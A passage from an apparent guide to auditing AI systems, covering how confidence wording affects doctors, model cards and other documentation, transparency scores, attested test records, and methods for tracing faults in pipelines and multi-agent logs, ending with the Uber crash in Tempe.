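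An API is still better for some jobs because the auditor can hold the settings constant, repeat a question hundreds of times and remove one instruction at a time, none of which is practical in an ordinary chat window. It usually makes sense to measure error rates in the product people use first, then use the API to find out where the errors come from.

### How presentation changes what people do

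The last part of the interface is the screen. A sepsis score of 0.62 might appear as "0.62", "62% risk" or a red box with the word "high". "62% risk" is misleading unless the score is calibrated, and the red box hides how close the patient was to "medium". The auditor has to test people as well as software to find out whether such choices affect decisions.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressions of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

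It would be a mistake to conclude that every assistant should express doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors choose between two possible answers. With plain wording, they follow 90% of the assistant's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With doubtful wording, they follow 80% and 35%. The result then depends on how good the assistant is:

| Assistant's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy, plain wording | Doctors' accuracy, doubtful wording |
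|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 75% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 78.5% |

Wording that expresses doubt helps doctors when the assistant is poor and harms them when it is good. Such wording would help most if the assistant used it only for answers that are likely to be wrong, so the auditor should compare the error rates of answers with and without it. If the rates are the same, the wording doesn't help doctors decide which answers to check.

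## Datasheets, model cards and other documents as evidence

Many of the checks described so far depend on facts that only the developers know, such as where the training records came from or which patients they left out of a test. Developers report these facts in documents, but they are usually describing their own work, so the auditor has to check whether anything supports each statement.

### What each document contains

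| Document | Main contents | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, uses to avoid | Are these data suitable for this purpose? |
| Model card | Version, intended uses, test data, results, limits | Did the developers test the model for this use and these patients? |
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets and software in the system, with versions and licences | Does a fault discovered elsewhere affect this system? |
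| EU Model Documentation Form | Training data, abilities, limits and permitted uses of a general-purpose model | Does a company that builds on the model know enough about it? |
| EU public summary of training content | Sources of the training data, by type | Whose data did the developers use? |

Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018 as a list of questions for the makers of a dataset. One question is whether there are obvious tasks the data should not be used for. If the answer is "decisions about children" and the hospital runs the sepsis model on its children's ward, the auditor has found a problem before testing anything. An auditor with access to the data can also check the answers against it, as Hong and colleagues did with the warning about personal information in CommonPool's datasheet.

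Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their template includes the decision threshold behind each result, and results for combinations of groups, such as women over 80. Auditors of output need both, but developers omit them more often than any other items. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examined 48 long cards for popular models, of which 45 gave no threshold and 44 gave no results for combinations of groups. The missing thresholds are less damning than the missing group results, because many of those models generate text or images and have no threshold to report.

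An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software used to build a system. If investigators find illegal images in a dataset, a hospital that has these lists for all its systems can search them for the dataset's name and learn within minutes which systems are affected.

The two EU documents apply to general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the hospital's chat assistant, not to its small sepsis model. The Model Documentation Form is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the Act requires developers to give such information to companies that build on their models. The Act generally exempts models released under a free and open-source licence,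 unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The public summary is for people outside the industry, such as writers who want to know whether a developer used their work. Its template, which the European Commission published in July 2025, divides the sources into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. Developers also use it to describe how they removed illegal content and respected limits on the use of copyrighted text.

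### What makes an entry checkable

Here are two invented entries for the same field, "Limitations", in a card for the sepsis model:

| Weak entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|
| "The model may be less accurate for some patients. Doctors should use their own judgement." | "We tested version 3.2 with a threshold of 0.60 on 1,000 records from two hospitals (January to June 2025, file attached). It missed 15 of 100 sepsis cases, including 9 of 30 in patients over 80. We did not test it on patients under 18." |

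The weak entry is true of almost every medical model, so no test result could contradict it. With the usable entry, an auditor can run version 3.2 on the same file and should find the same 15 missed cases. The auditor can also use the counts to calculate that the 30% rate for patients over 80 has a margin of error of about 16 points, which would be impossible from the percentage alone. The sentence about untested patients is useful too, because the hospital can compare it with the ages of its own patients.

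*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines a data summary for Microsoft's language model Phi-4. One question was whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data. The answer was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." That may well be true, but it doesn't give the yes or no the question required, or the names of the sources and dates of collection that should follow a yes.

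Chae and colleagues found the same weakness in the safety sections of model cards. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying which tests they ran, what went wrong or how hard someone had to try to get a harmful answer.

### More cards, but uneven contents

The usual baseline for completeness is a study by Liang and colleagues (2024), who analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, only 44.2% of models had a card. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the site's 500 most downloaded models meant for others to build on and found cards for 498. The higher figure is not evidence that documentation has become nearly universal in two years, because the baseline also included thousands of models that hardly anyone uses.

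In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards in 11 categories. They marked a category "detailed" if the card had specific information such as figures, "mentioned only" if it had general statements, and "absent" if it had nothing. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation, 60% bias and fairness, 60% uses to avoid, and 20% interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. The cards often had only general statements about safety and bias.

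The paper describes several important categories as below 50%, but interpretability is the only one with a figure below 50% in its text. In the other safety categories, the shortfall is mostly a lack of detail.

The cards and the documents of five leading models used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a program that searches only for the heading "Intended use" would miss a lot of relevant text. An auditor should therefore read the whole card before reporting that something is absent.

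Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models score the public documents of 50 AI models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Each model's documents could lose up to 4 points for not covering deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of 200 points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations, where a model makes things up. The method is cheap enough to repeat every week, but the paper doesn't compare the scores with human judgement.

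### When a filled field contains nothing

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested a different kind of document. They took all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads for which they could produce a valid record, and used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials. They then counted which fields had an entry:

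| Field | Share of records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metric | 0% |

Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A program that checked for empty fields would have passed nearly all the records. The hospital had the same problem when its software replaced every missing weight with 75 kg.

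The tool also gives each record a score out of 100, and the average was 54.31. This score overstates how complete the documentation is, because every record got the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the file format and a serial number, which reveal nothing about the model. Records averaged 8 of 20 points for metadata, 16.4 of 20 for basic identification, 6.8 of 10 for links, and only 5.9 of 30 for the information that belongs in a model card. These add up to about 57, and penalties for missing fields lowered the average to 54.31.

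The zeros are also suspicious because Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of their cards, which makes it very unlikely that none of the 97,940 models had any. The zero for intended use is doubtful too. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards. Those cards were more than twice as long as the typical card for a popular model, so the true share is probably lower, but it isn't zero. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may fail to extract some information. An auditor who finds an empty field in a generated bill of materials should check the original card before concluding that the developer left the information out.

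### The first summaries of training content

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although the Commission could not enforce this until August 2026. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for these summaries and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed the Phi-4 document, which has a similar structure, though Microsoft may not have intended it as a summary under the law.

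They divided the template into 242 small questions, for example whether the developer had given its name and, separately, a contact address. Each answer got 1 point if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly so and 0 if not, multiplied by a weight for importance. "Transparency" in the results means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" that people can find and understand it:

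| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The overall figures are approximate. Averaging the paper's section scores, which is its stated method, gives transparency scores 1 to 6 points higher, but the ranking stays the same.

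The four good results show that developers can complete the template properly, which matters because companies might otherwise argue that it requires too much. They don't show what the largest companies will publish, since those four developers had volunteered early. A high score can also reflect how little a developer had to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. The evaluators also had the documents but not the training data, so they couldn't tell whether a developer had left out a source.

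### Scores for whole companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose about their most important model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

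Part of the fall comes from changes in the index and in who supplied the information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter standards for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that every company in the index submitted a report in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

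Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stricter marking alone would also hardly explain why scores fell by such different amounts, from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. For an auditor, the most important gap may be that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Developers of the most advanced models also rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

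Such scores depend heavily on what the researchers decide to count. xAI ranked near the bottom of the index, but in the same month Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%, among the best scores of any company. In their scheme, safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of the score and training data 15%. Of the index's 100 indicators, 20 concern data, nine concern computing power, and many others cover what happens after release. A company that publishes its safety tests but little else could therefore do well in their scheme and badly on the index. The hospital should ignore the total and look up the items it needs.

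### Documents for people who build on a model

Chae and colleagues object that model cards mainly contain what developers want to report, such as performance, and too little of what others need to build on a model safely, particularly information about its origins. Many developers train a model partly on an older model's answers. If the hospital's chat assistant refuses to discuss morphine, its supplier may be unable to tell whether the refusals come from the supplier's own training or from a model that someone else built years ago.

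Customers don't seem to put much pressure on developers to improve their documentation. Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms the documents contained. The company that made the model mattered much more. About 75% of the models had some safety information, but the researchers searched for keywords, so a single sentence may have been enough to count.

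Good cards can still be useful to people who build on a model. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) checked every sentence in ten model cards and ten datasheets for information that engineers could use to specify what a system must do, how well and under which conditions. They found it in 83% of the sentences in the cards and 88% of those in the datasheets. According to Llama 2's card, for example, Meta tested the model only in English. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients can turn this into a requirement to test the model in Spanish.

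However, Peng and colleagues deliberately chose good documents, from authors who had cited the original proposals, so their figures show what a card can contain rather than what is typical. A relevant sentence may also be false or too vague to test.

One remedy is to make certain fields compulsory. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would name the earlier models a model learned from, describe how its developers shaped its behaviour, and report tests under realistic misuse. Mamirov and colleagues suggest 20 to 30 essential fields in a machine-readable format. Critics reply that compulsory disclosure has often failed, since most people ignore privacy notices, and that it takes up developers' time. Chae and colleagues answer that software developers can use such information better than ordinary consumers can, which seems reasonable.

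Placeholder text is harder to prevent, because a developer can fill any compulsory text field with an empty phrase. Smaller fields would help. If the form had separate fields for the model version, the threshold, the number of sepsis cases tested and the number missed, software could reject the weak entry for the sepsis model because it contains no numbers, but it still couldn't check whether any numbers entered were true.

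### Cards written by language models

Writing a good model card takes time, so many developers don't do it, and researchers have tried using language models instead. Toma and colleagues built two tools, one of which rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template. It kept 93.8% of the information in the typical card but only 47.9% in the worst case. It also invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections. This happened most often in the sections on ethical considerations and intended users, where the tool tended to add groups such as "educators" that the developers had never mentioned. An auditor could mistake these additions for the developers' decisions.

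The second tool writes a new card from a model's files and research paper. A jury of language models checked 48 of these cards and found errors in 22, nearly half. Those 22 cards had one to three faulty sections each, about 31 in total, or roughly 2% of all sections. In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were guesses that no source supported.

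Some of these errors were useful to find. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the tool took a value of 80 for a technical setting from the paper, but the model's configuration file has 128. An auditor would want to know about this inconsistency between the developers' own sources.

The real error rate may be higher than these results suggest. Nobody checked the jury's decisions by hand, and the jury was given only the files each card cited, so it could miss contradictions in other files. All 48 models were popular and already had detailed cards. The tool relied mostly on research papers, which many models without a card probably lack.

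A larger test points the same way. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write cards from research papers alone and compared the results with 2,541 reference documents. The best model filled 78.6% of the model card fields that the references had filled. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to select the evidence for the references. Gemma 3 filled nearly as many fields (73.4%), but judges gave its cards 3.94 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.55 for the best model. The models did worst on subjects such as ethics, where the papers contain little information. Zhang and colleagues advise people to treat generated cards as drafts.

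Generating model cards with a language model can save developers a lot of typing, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. If the supplier never tested the sepsis model on patients over 80, the correct entry is "not tested", but the language model may write something more reassuring.

### Signed and attested records

A developer can also produce a record automatically while training or testing a model. Among the tools Erfan and colleagues mention, AIBoMGen creates a signed bill of materials during training, and Laminator uses special hardware to produce "property cards" that other people can verify.

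A digital signature alone shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't make the record true, because a supplier can sign a false statement as easily as a correct one. Hardware attestation goes further. It uses the same kind of chip that can confirm which model is behind an API, and connects the statement to a particular run. For the sepsis model, it could work like this:

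1. The supplier loads the model, the test records and the test program into a sealed area of a chip.
2. The chip calculates a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single character.
3. The program runs the test. The chip signs a statement that contains the three hashes and the result, using a secret key that the supplier can't read.
4. The auditor checks the signature, calculates the hash of the model in use at the hospital, and compares it with the one in the statement.

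If the hashes match, the auditor knows that this program produced this result when it tested this model on these records. The supplier can't have invented the result or tested a better model than the one it sold. If the hospital later installs version 3.3, the hash will no longer match, which shows that the old result doesn't apply to the new version.

Attestation doesn't show that the test was good. If a clerk has recorded mild cases of sepsis as "no sepsis", as in the earlier example, a chip will certify the misleading scores and the hospital will still buy the worse model. A chip also can't confirm statements that don't come from a computation, such as a claim that patients agreed to the use of their records or that the model is suitable for children.

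A supplier can also choose which genuine results to publish. Suppose the sepsis model catches 85% of cases on average, and the hospital requires 90 out of 100. The model has about a 10% chance of reaching 90 on a random sample of 100 cases. If the supplier tests it on 20 different samples, the chance that at least one result reaches 90 is about 88%. The supplier can then publish that result with a valid signature and withhold the others. To prevent this, the hospital can choose the test records, keep them secret until the day of the test, and accept only the first run.

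## Tracing a bad result back to its source

Suppose that one morning a doctor at the hospital sees the label "high" beside a patient who turns out to have influenza, not sepsis. To find out what went wrong in this case, an auditor needs a record of what each component received and passed on that morning, because a datasheet and a model card describe the system only in general.

### The records an auditor needs

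Each entry in the log should give the time, the version of the component, its input and its output. All entries for the same request also need a shared identifier, so that the auditor can put them together:

| Time | Step | Version | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | Scales send the weight | Scale software 4.0 | (none) | Weight 154 |
| 08:14:03 | API passes on the record | Schema 12 | Weight 154, temperature 38.4 | The same values |
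| 08:14:04 | Model calculates a score | Model 3.2 | The same values | 0.62 |
| 08:14:04 | Program adds a label | Threshold 0.60 | 0.62 | "High" |
| 08:14:05 | Screen shows the label | Screen software 5.1 | "High" | Red box, "high" |

The auditor works backwards from the screen, which showed the label it received. "High" is the right label for 0.62. Model 3.2 gives 0.62 again when the auditor reruns it on the same values, and the API passed on the record unchanged. That leaves the weight, recorded as 154. The patient weighed 70 kg at the last visit, and the scales had sent the weight in pounds. With 70 in place of 154, the model gives 0.58, which is "medium". A score of 0.58 may still be too high for someone with influenza, but the auditor would need data from many patients to judge that.

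If the hospital had kept only the final label, the auditor could not tell a wrong weight from a lowered threshold. The auditor also needs to know which version of the model ran that morning, because today's version may give a different score. The computers' clocks have to agree too. If the clock on the nurse's computer is five minutes slow, a correction made after the score can appear to have come before it.

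Rerunning an AI agent is harder than rerunning a sepsis model. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that only 70 of 94 runs by agents that write software replayed exactly. In the others, a command typically printed something that changes every time, such as a random token. In half of them, the first mismatch came by step 17. The log should therefore contain the results of an agent's commands as well as the commands, so that an auditor can read what happened in the original run even if the rerun differs.

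### Listing and ranking possible faults

Before any failure, engineers can prepare a list of places to look. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. They commonly rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. Here is a short invented example:

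| Possible fault | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales send pounds | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Label program uses an old threshold | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Screen shows the previous patient's score | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| API drops the temperature | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |

An auditor with this list would check the scales early. But the ratings are only rough ranks, and multiplying them assumes that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. Showing the previous patient's score could kill someone, yet it ranks third. Engineers should therefore separately review every fault with a very high severity rating. The list also includes only faults that somebody thought of, and it covers them one at a time.

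Auditors can apply a related technique, the hazard and operability study, to the links between parts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses it on an underwater vehicle. For each flow of data, the analysts asked what would happen if, for example, the data arrived late or had the wrong value. A wrong value from the object detector could make the vehicle steer erratically or hit the structure it was inspecting. The analysts then combined these chains of events into fault trees.

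### Calculating how faults combine

A fault tree uses gates to join the possible causes of a bad result. At an AND gate, all the causes below have to occur together. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. This invented tree has one of each:

- **A wrong record reaches the model (OR)**
  - The API garbles the record: 0.5% of records
  - A wrong weight gets through (AND)
    - The scales send pounds: 4% of records
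    - The comparison with the patient's last weight misses it: 25% of cases, because those patients are new

If the causes are independent, the chances multiply at the AND gate:

0.04 × 0.25 = 1%

At the OR gate, the auditor multiplies the chances that nothing goes wrong and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1.5%

Repairing the API would lower the total to 1%, and repairing the scales would lower it to 0.5%. But the causes may not be independent. If the ward with the faulty scales admits mostly new patients, the comparison might miss 75% of the wrong weights. The AND gate's probability would then be 3%, and the total would rise to about 3.5%.

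A component fault tree splits a fault tree into smaller trees, one for each component, and joins them where the components exchange data. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) explains that a change to one component then stays within that component's tree, while in a classic fault tree the analyst has to find the right places to change. If the hospital replaced its API, the engineers would redo only the API's tree.

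*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022), a paper on machine safety, mentions component fault trees only as one of the models that an assurance case can draw on. Davis and colleagues cite it as an example of an audit that implements them. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. It helps trace faults because it lists what each component assumes about its input and which earlier component has to guarantee that assumption. After a failure, the auditor can look for the assumption that didn't hold, such as that all weights are in kilograms.

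Engineers can also use a fault tree to set a target for the model, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) suggests. Suppose the hospital accepts a wrong score for 2% of patients, and every wrong record leads to a wrong score. Wrong records already account for 1.5%, so the model itself may cause errors in only about 0.5% of cases, which is an ambitious target. According to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks generally get between 0.1% and 10% of cases wrong, whereas the strictest level in industrial safety standards allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. A fault tree also treats every event as either happening or not, which suits a broken cable better than a score that is slightly too high.

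### Replacing one part's output with a correct one

The auditor who replaced 154 with 70 and reran the model was doing a small swap test. Applying the same method to many cases can show which component causes most of the bad results.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested it on a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what it sees, a language model turns the words into as many as 500 captions without seeing the photograph, and a ranking component picks the best one. Online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 photographs. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the rest of it as usual, and had workers judge the final captions:

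| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking. The result is less surprising given how the workers corrected the ranking. They looked at the photograph and chose from the ten best captions, which is almost the same as correcting the final answer. Any swap at the end of a sequence has this advantage. A swap also shows how much a perfect component would help, though nobody may know how to build one.

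Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers removed the word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, wrote about a person instead. Across all the photographs, correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model often couldn't use the right verb sensibly, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

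The most expensive version of the test, with every component corrected, cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with months of work on the wrong component. But the test only works if people can read and correct what passes between components, such as a list of words. They can't do this with the numbers in a neural network's hidden layers.

### When two faults hide each other

Correcting one part at a time can miss faults that have the same effect. Suppose the hospital's chat assistant gives a wrong dose in 20% of its answers. Its search tool finds an outdated guideline (fault A), and its system prompt contains a table copied from the same guideline (fault B). Either is usually enough to produce the old dose:

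| Repair | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Only A | 18% |
| Only B | 19% |
| Both | 5% |

An engineer who tried each repair separately would probably conclude that neither fault mattered much. Together, the repairs remove 15 percentage points of error. To divide the credit between them, the auditor can calculate what each repair adds in both possible orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
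|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 18 = 2 points | 18 − 5 = 13 points |
| B first, then A | 19 − 5 = 14 points | 20 − 19 = 1 point |
| Average | 8 points | 7 points |

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation. The credits add up to the full 15 points, but they don't predict what a single repair would achieve. A hospital that repaired only A would gain 2 points, even though A's credit is 8.

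The number of tests doubles with each additional fault, so three faults require testing eight combinations of repairs. The main results by Nushi and colleagues cover five of the eight combinations for their three components, which is too few to calculate the average credits. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that estimates Shapley values for an AI agent's steps by rerunning them. Its developer tested it on artificial cases with known causes, so it is unclear how well it works on real ones.

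### Comparing a system with itself

Swap tests usually need people to supply the correct outputs. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) avoid this by stress-testing each component. They tried the method on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects near the track and five classifiers read their details, such as the number on a speed sign.

The test has four steps:

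1. Run the system on a photograph, then on an altered copy, for instance with artificial fog.
2. Record an execution trace of each run, which lists the components that ran, their inputs and outputs, and where each output went next.
3. Check the expected relations between the two runs. In fog, the detector may miss objects but must not find new ones, and the objects it still finds must keep their labels and almost the same position. A classifier must give the same answer both times.
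4. Count how often each component breaks its relations when the system as a whole fails, which here means that at least one component has broken a relation.

If *Fᵢ* is the share of failures in which component *i* broke a relation, its score is

αᵢ = *Fᵢ* / Σ *Fⱼ*

The scores should therefore add up to 1, but the published ones don't. For fog, the detector has 0.45, the speed sign classifier 0.30 and the main signal classifier 0.10, a total of 0.85. Across ten kinds of alteration, the totals range from about 0.10 to 1.05. The published scores may be the values before the final division. In that case, dividing by the total gives the detector 53% in fog and 52% with one kind of image noise, where its published score is only 0.13. Someone who read the published scores as shares of the blame would wrongly conclude that the detector was much less to blame with noisy images than in fog.

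Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that a high score shows association, not cause. Their counting rule makes this worse because it also adds to a classifier's count when the classifier runs on only one of the two photographs. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed sign classifier never runs on the foggy photograph, but its count still rises. An auditor could test for this by giving the classifier the area of the foggy photograph where the detector found the sign in the clear one. If the classifier then reads the sign correctly, the detector is at fault.

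Consistent answers can still be wrong, as with the personality tests for job applicants. As a check, the researchers estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true figures, but they ranked the wrong classifier last. The estimates were 81.33% for a custom network and 81.74% for VGG16, and the true figures were 80.00% and 79.84%. The two are so close that the mistake hardly matters, but it shows that small differences between scores are not a good reason to replace a component.

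### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Agents produce long logs in which many steps look slightly wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

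The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for the exact step was only 14.2%. Later work has raised the second figure considerably:

| Method | Right step, automatically built systems | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o reads one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
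| EMFA, with GPT-4o (2026) | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Best newer model, without a special method (2026) | 52.4% | 39.3% |

Failures in the hand-built system are harder to trace because its logs run to as many as 130 steps, compared with at most 10 for the others. The GPT-4o figures for 2025 are from tests where the model wasn't given the correct answer to the agents' task.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called EMFA. It traces information backwards from the wrong answer to the steps that supplied it, then works forwards to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. From the resulting list of up to four suspicious steps, a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. EMFA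 does not rerun any part of the run, so this judgment is untested.

The last row is from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. It combines results from GPT-5.6 Terra on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. Better models seem to have helped about as much as better methods. But the 39.3% is 11 of 28 logs, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the table can't show which approach is better.

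The labels are uncertain. For a similar benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that agreement between the experts' first, independent labels was 0.72 for the component at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some failures may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for one by replaying 596 failed runs of customer service agents and could confirm it in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up too early, and the researchers labelled the point where it gave up. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, therefore matches the label 67% to 96% of the time, but it does little better than chance on the failures that replay can confirm.

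Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 failures were all made by adding one error to a successful run. But planted errors can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads one step at a time, so it can't notice when a step contradicts an earlier one. It found 95% of the planted errors in one agent system and all of them in another, where the language model GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. Models trained on the second system's labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the faulty step. A high score on errors like these is therefore not a good reason for an auditor to buy a fault-finding tool.

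*VERSE* (2026) also concludes that reading a log reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than it reveals which step failed. A better test is to repair the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied this test to 62 failures in a simulated online shop. A model reads the log, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract that of five placebo runs, which restart at the same step with the agent's original action. The placebo runs are necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded.

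Grok 4.7 had the largest gain of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them. No model could repair five of the failures. In one run, an agent sent a customer a faulty email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none under the placebo. Intervening at either step helped, so the failure may not have a single cause.

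This kind of replay requires an environment that researchers can restore exactly. The hospital can restore a copy of its system with invented patients, but it can't undo an email that an agent has already sent to a real patient.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019. The car's logs allowed investigators to reconstruct how the software had classified her and what it had predicted:

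| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
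| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow down and sounds a warning |

The detector had found her early enough for the car to stop. At the first detection, the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second). Hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

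The wrong classifications caused harm mainly by disrupting the next part of the software, which predicted where objects would go. Whenever an object's classification changed, this part stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted her path even while it misclassified her as a vehicle. The software also could not classify someone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

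Uber's engineers had deliberately added the final one-second delay before hard braking in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever the car drove itself.

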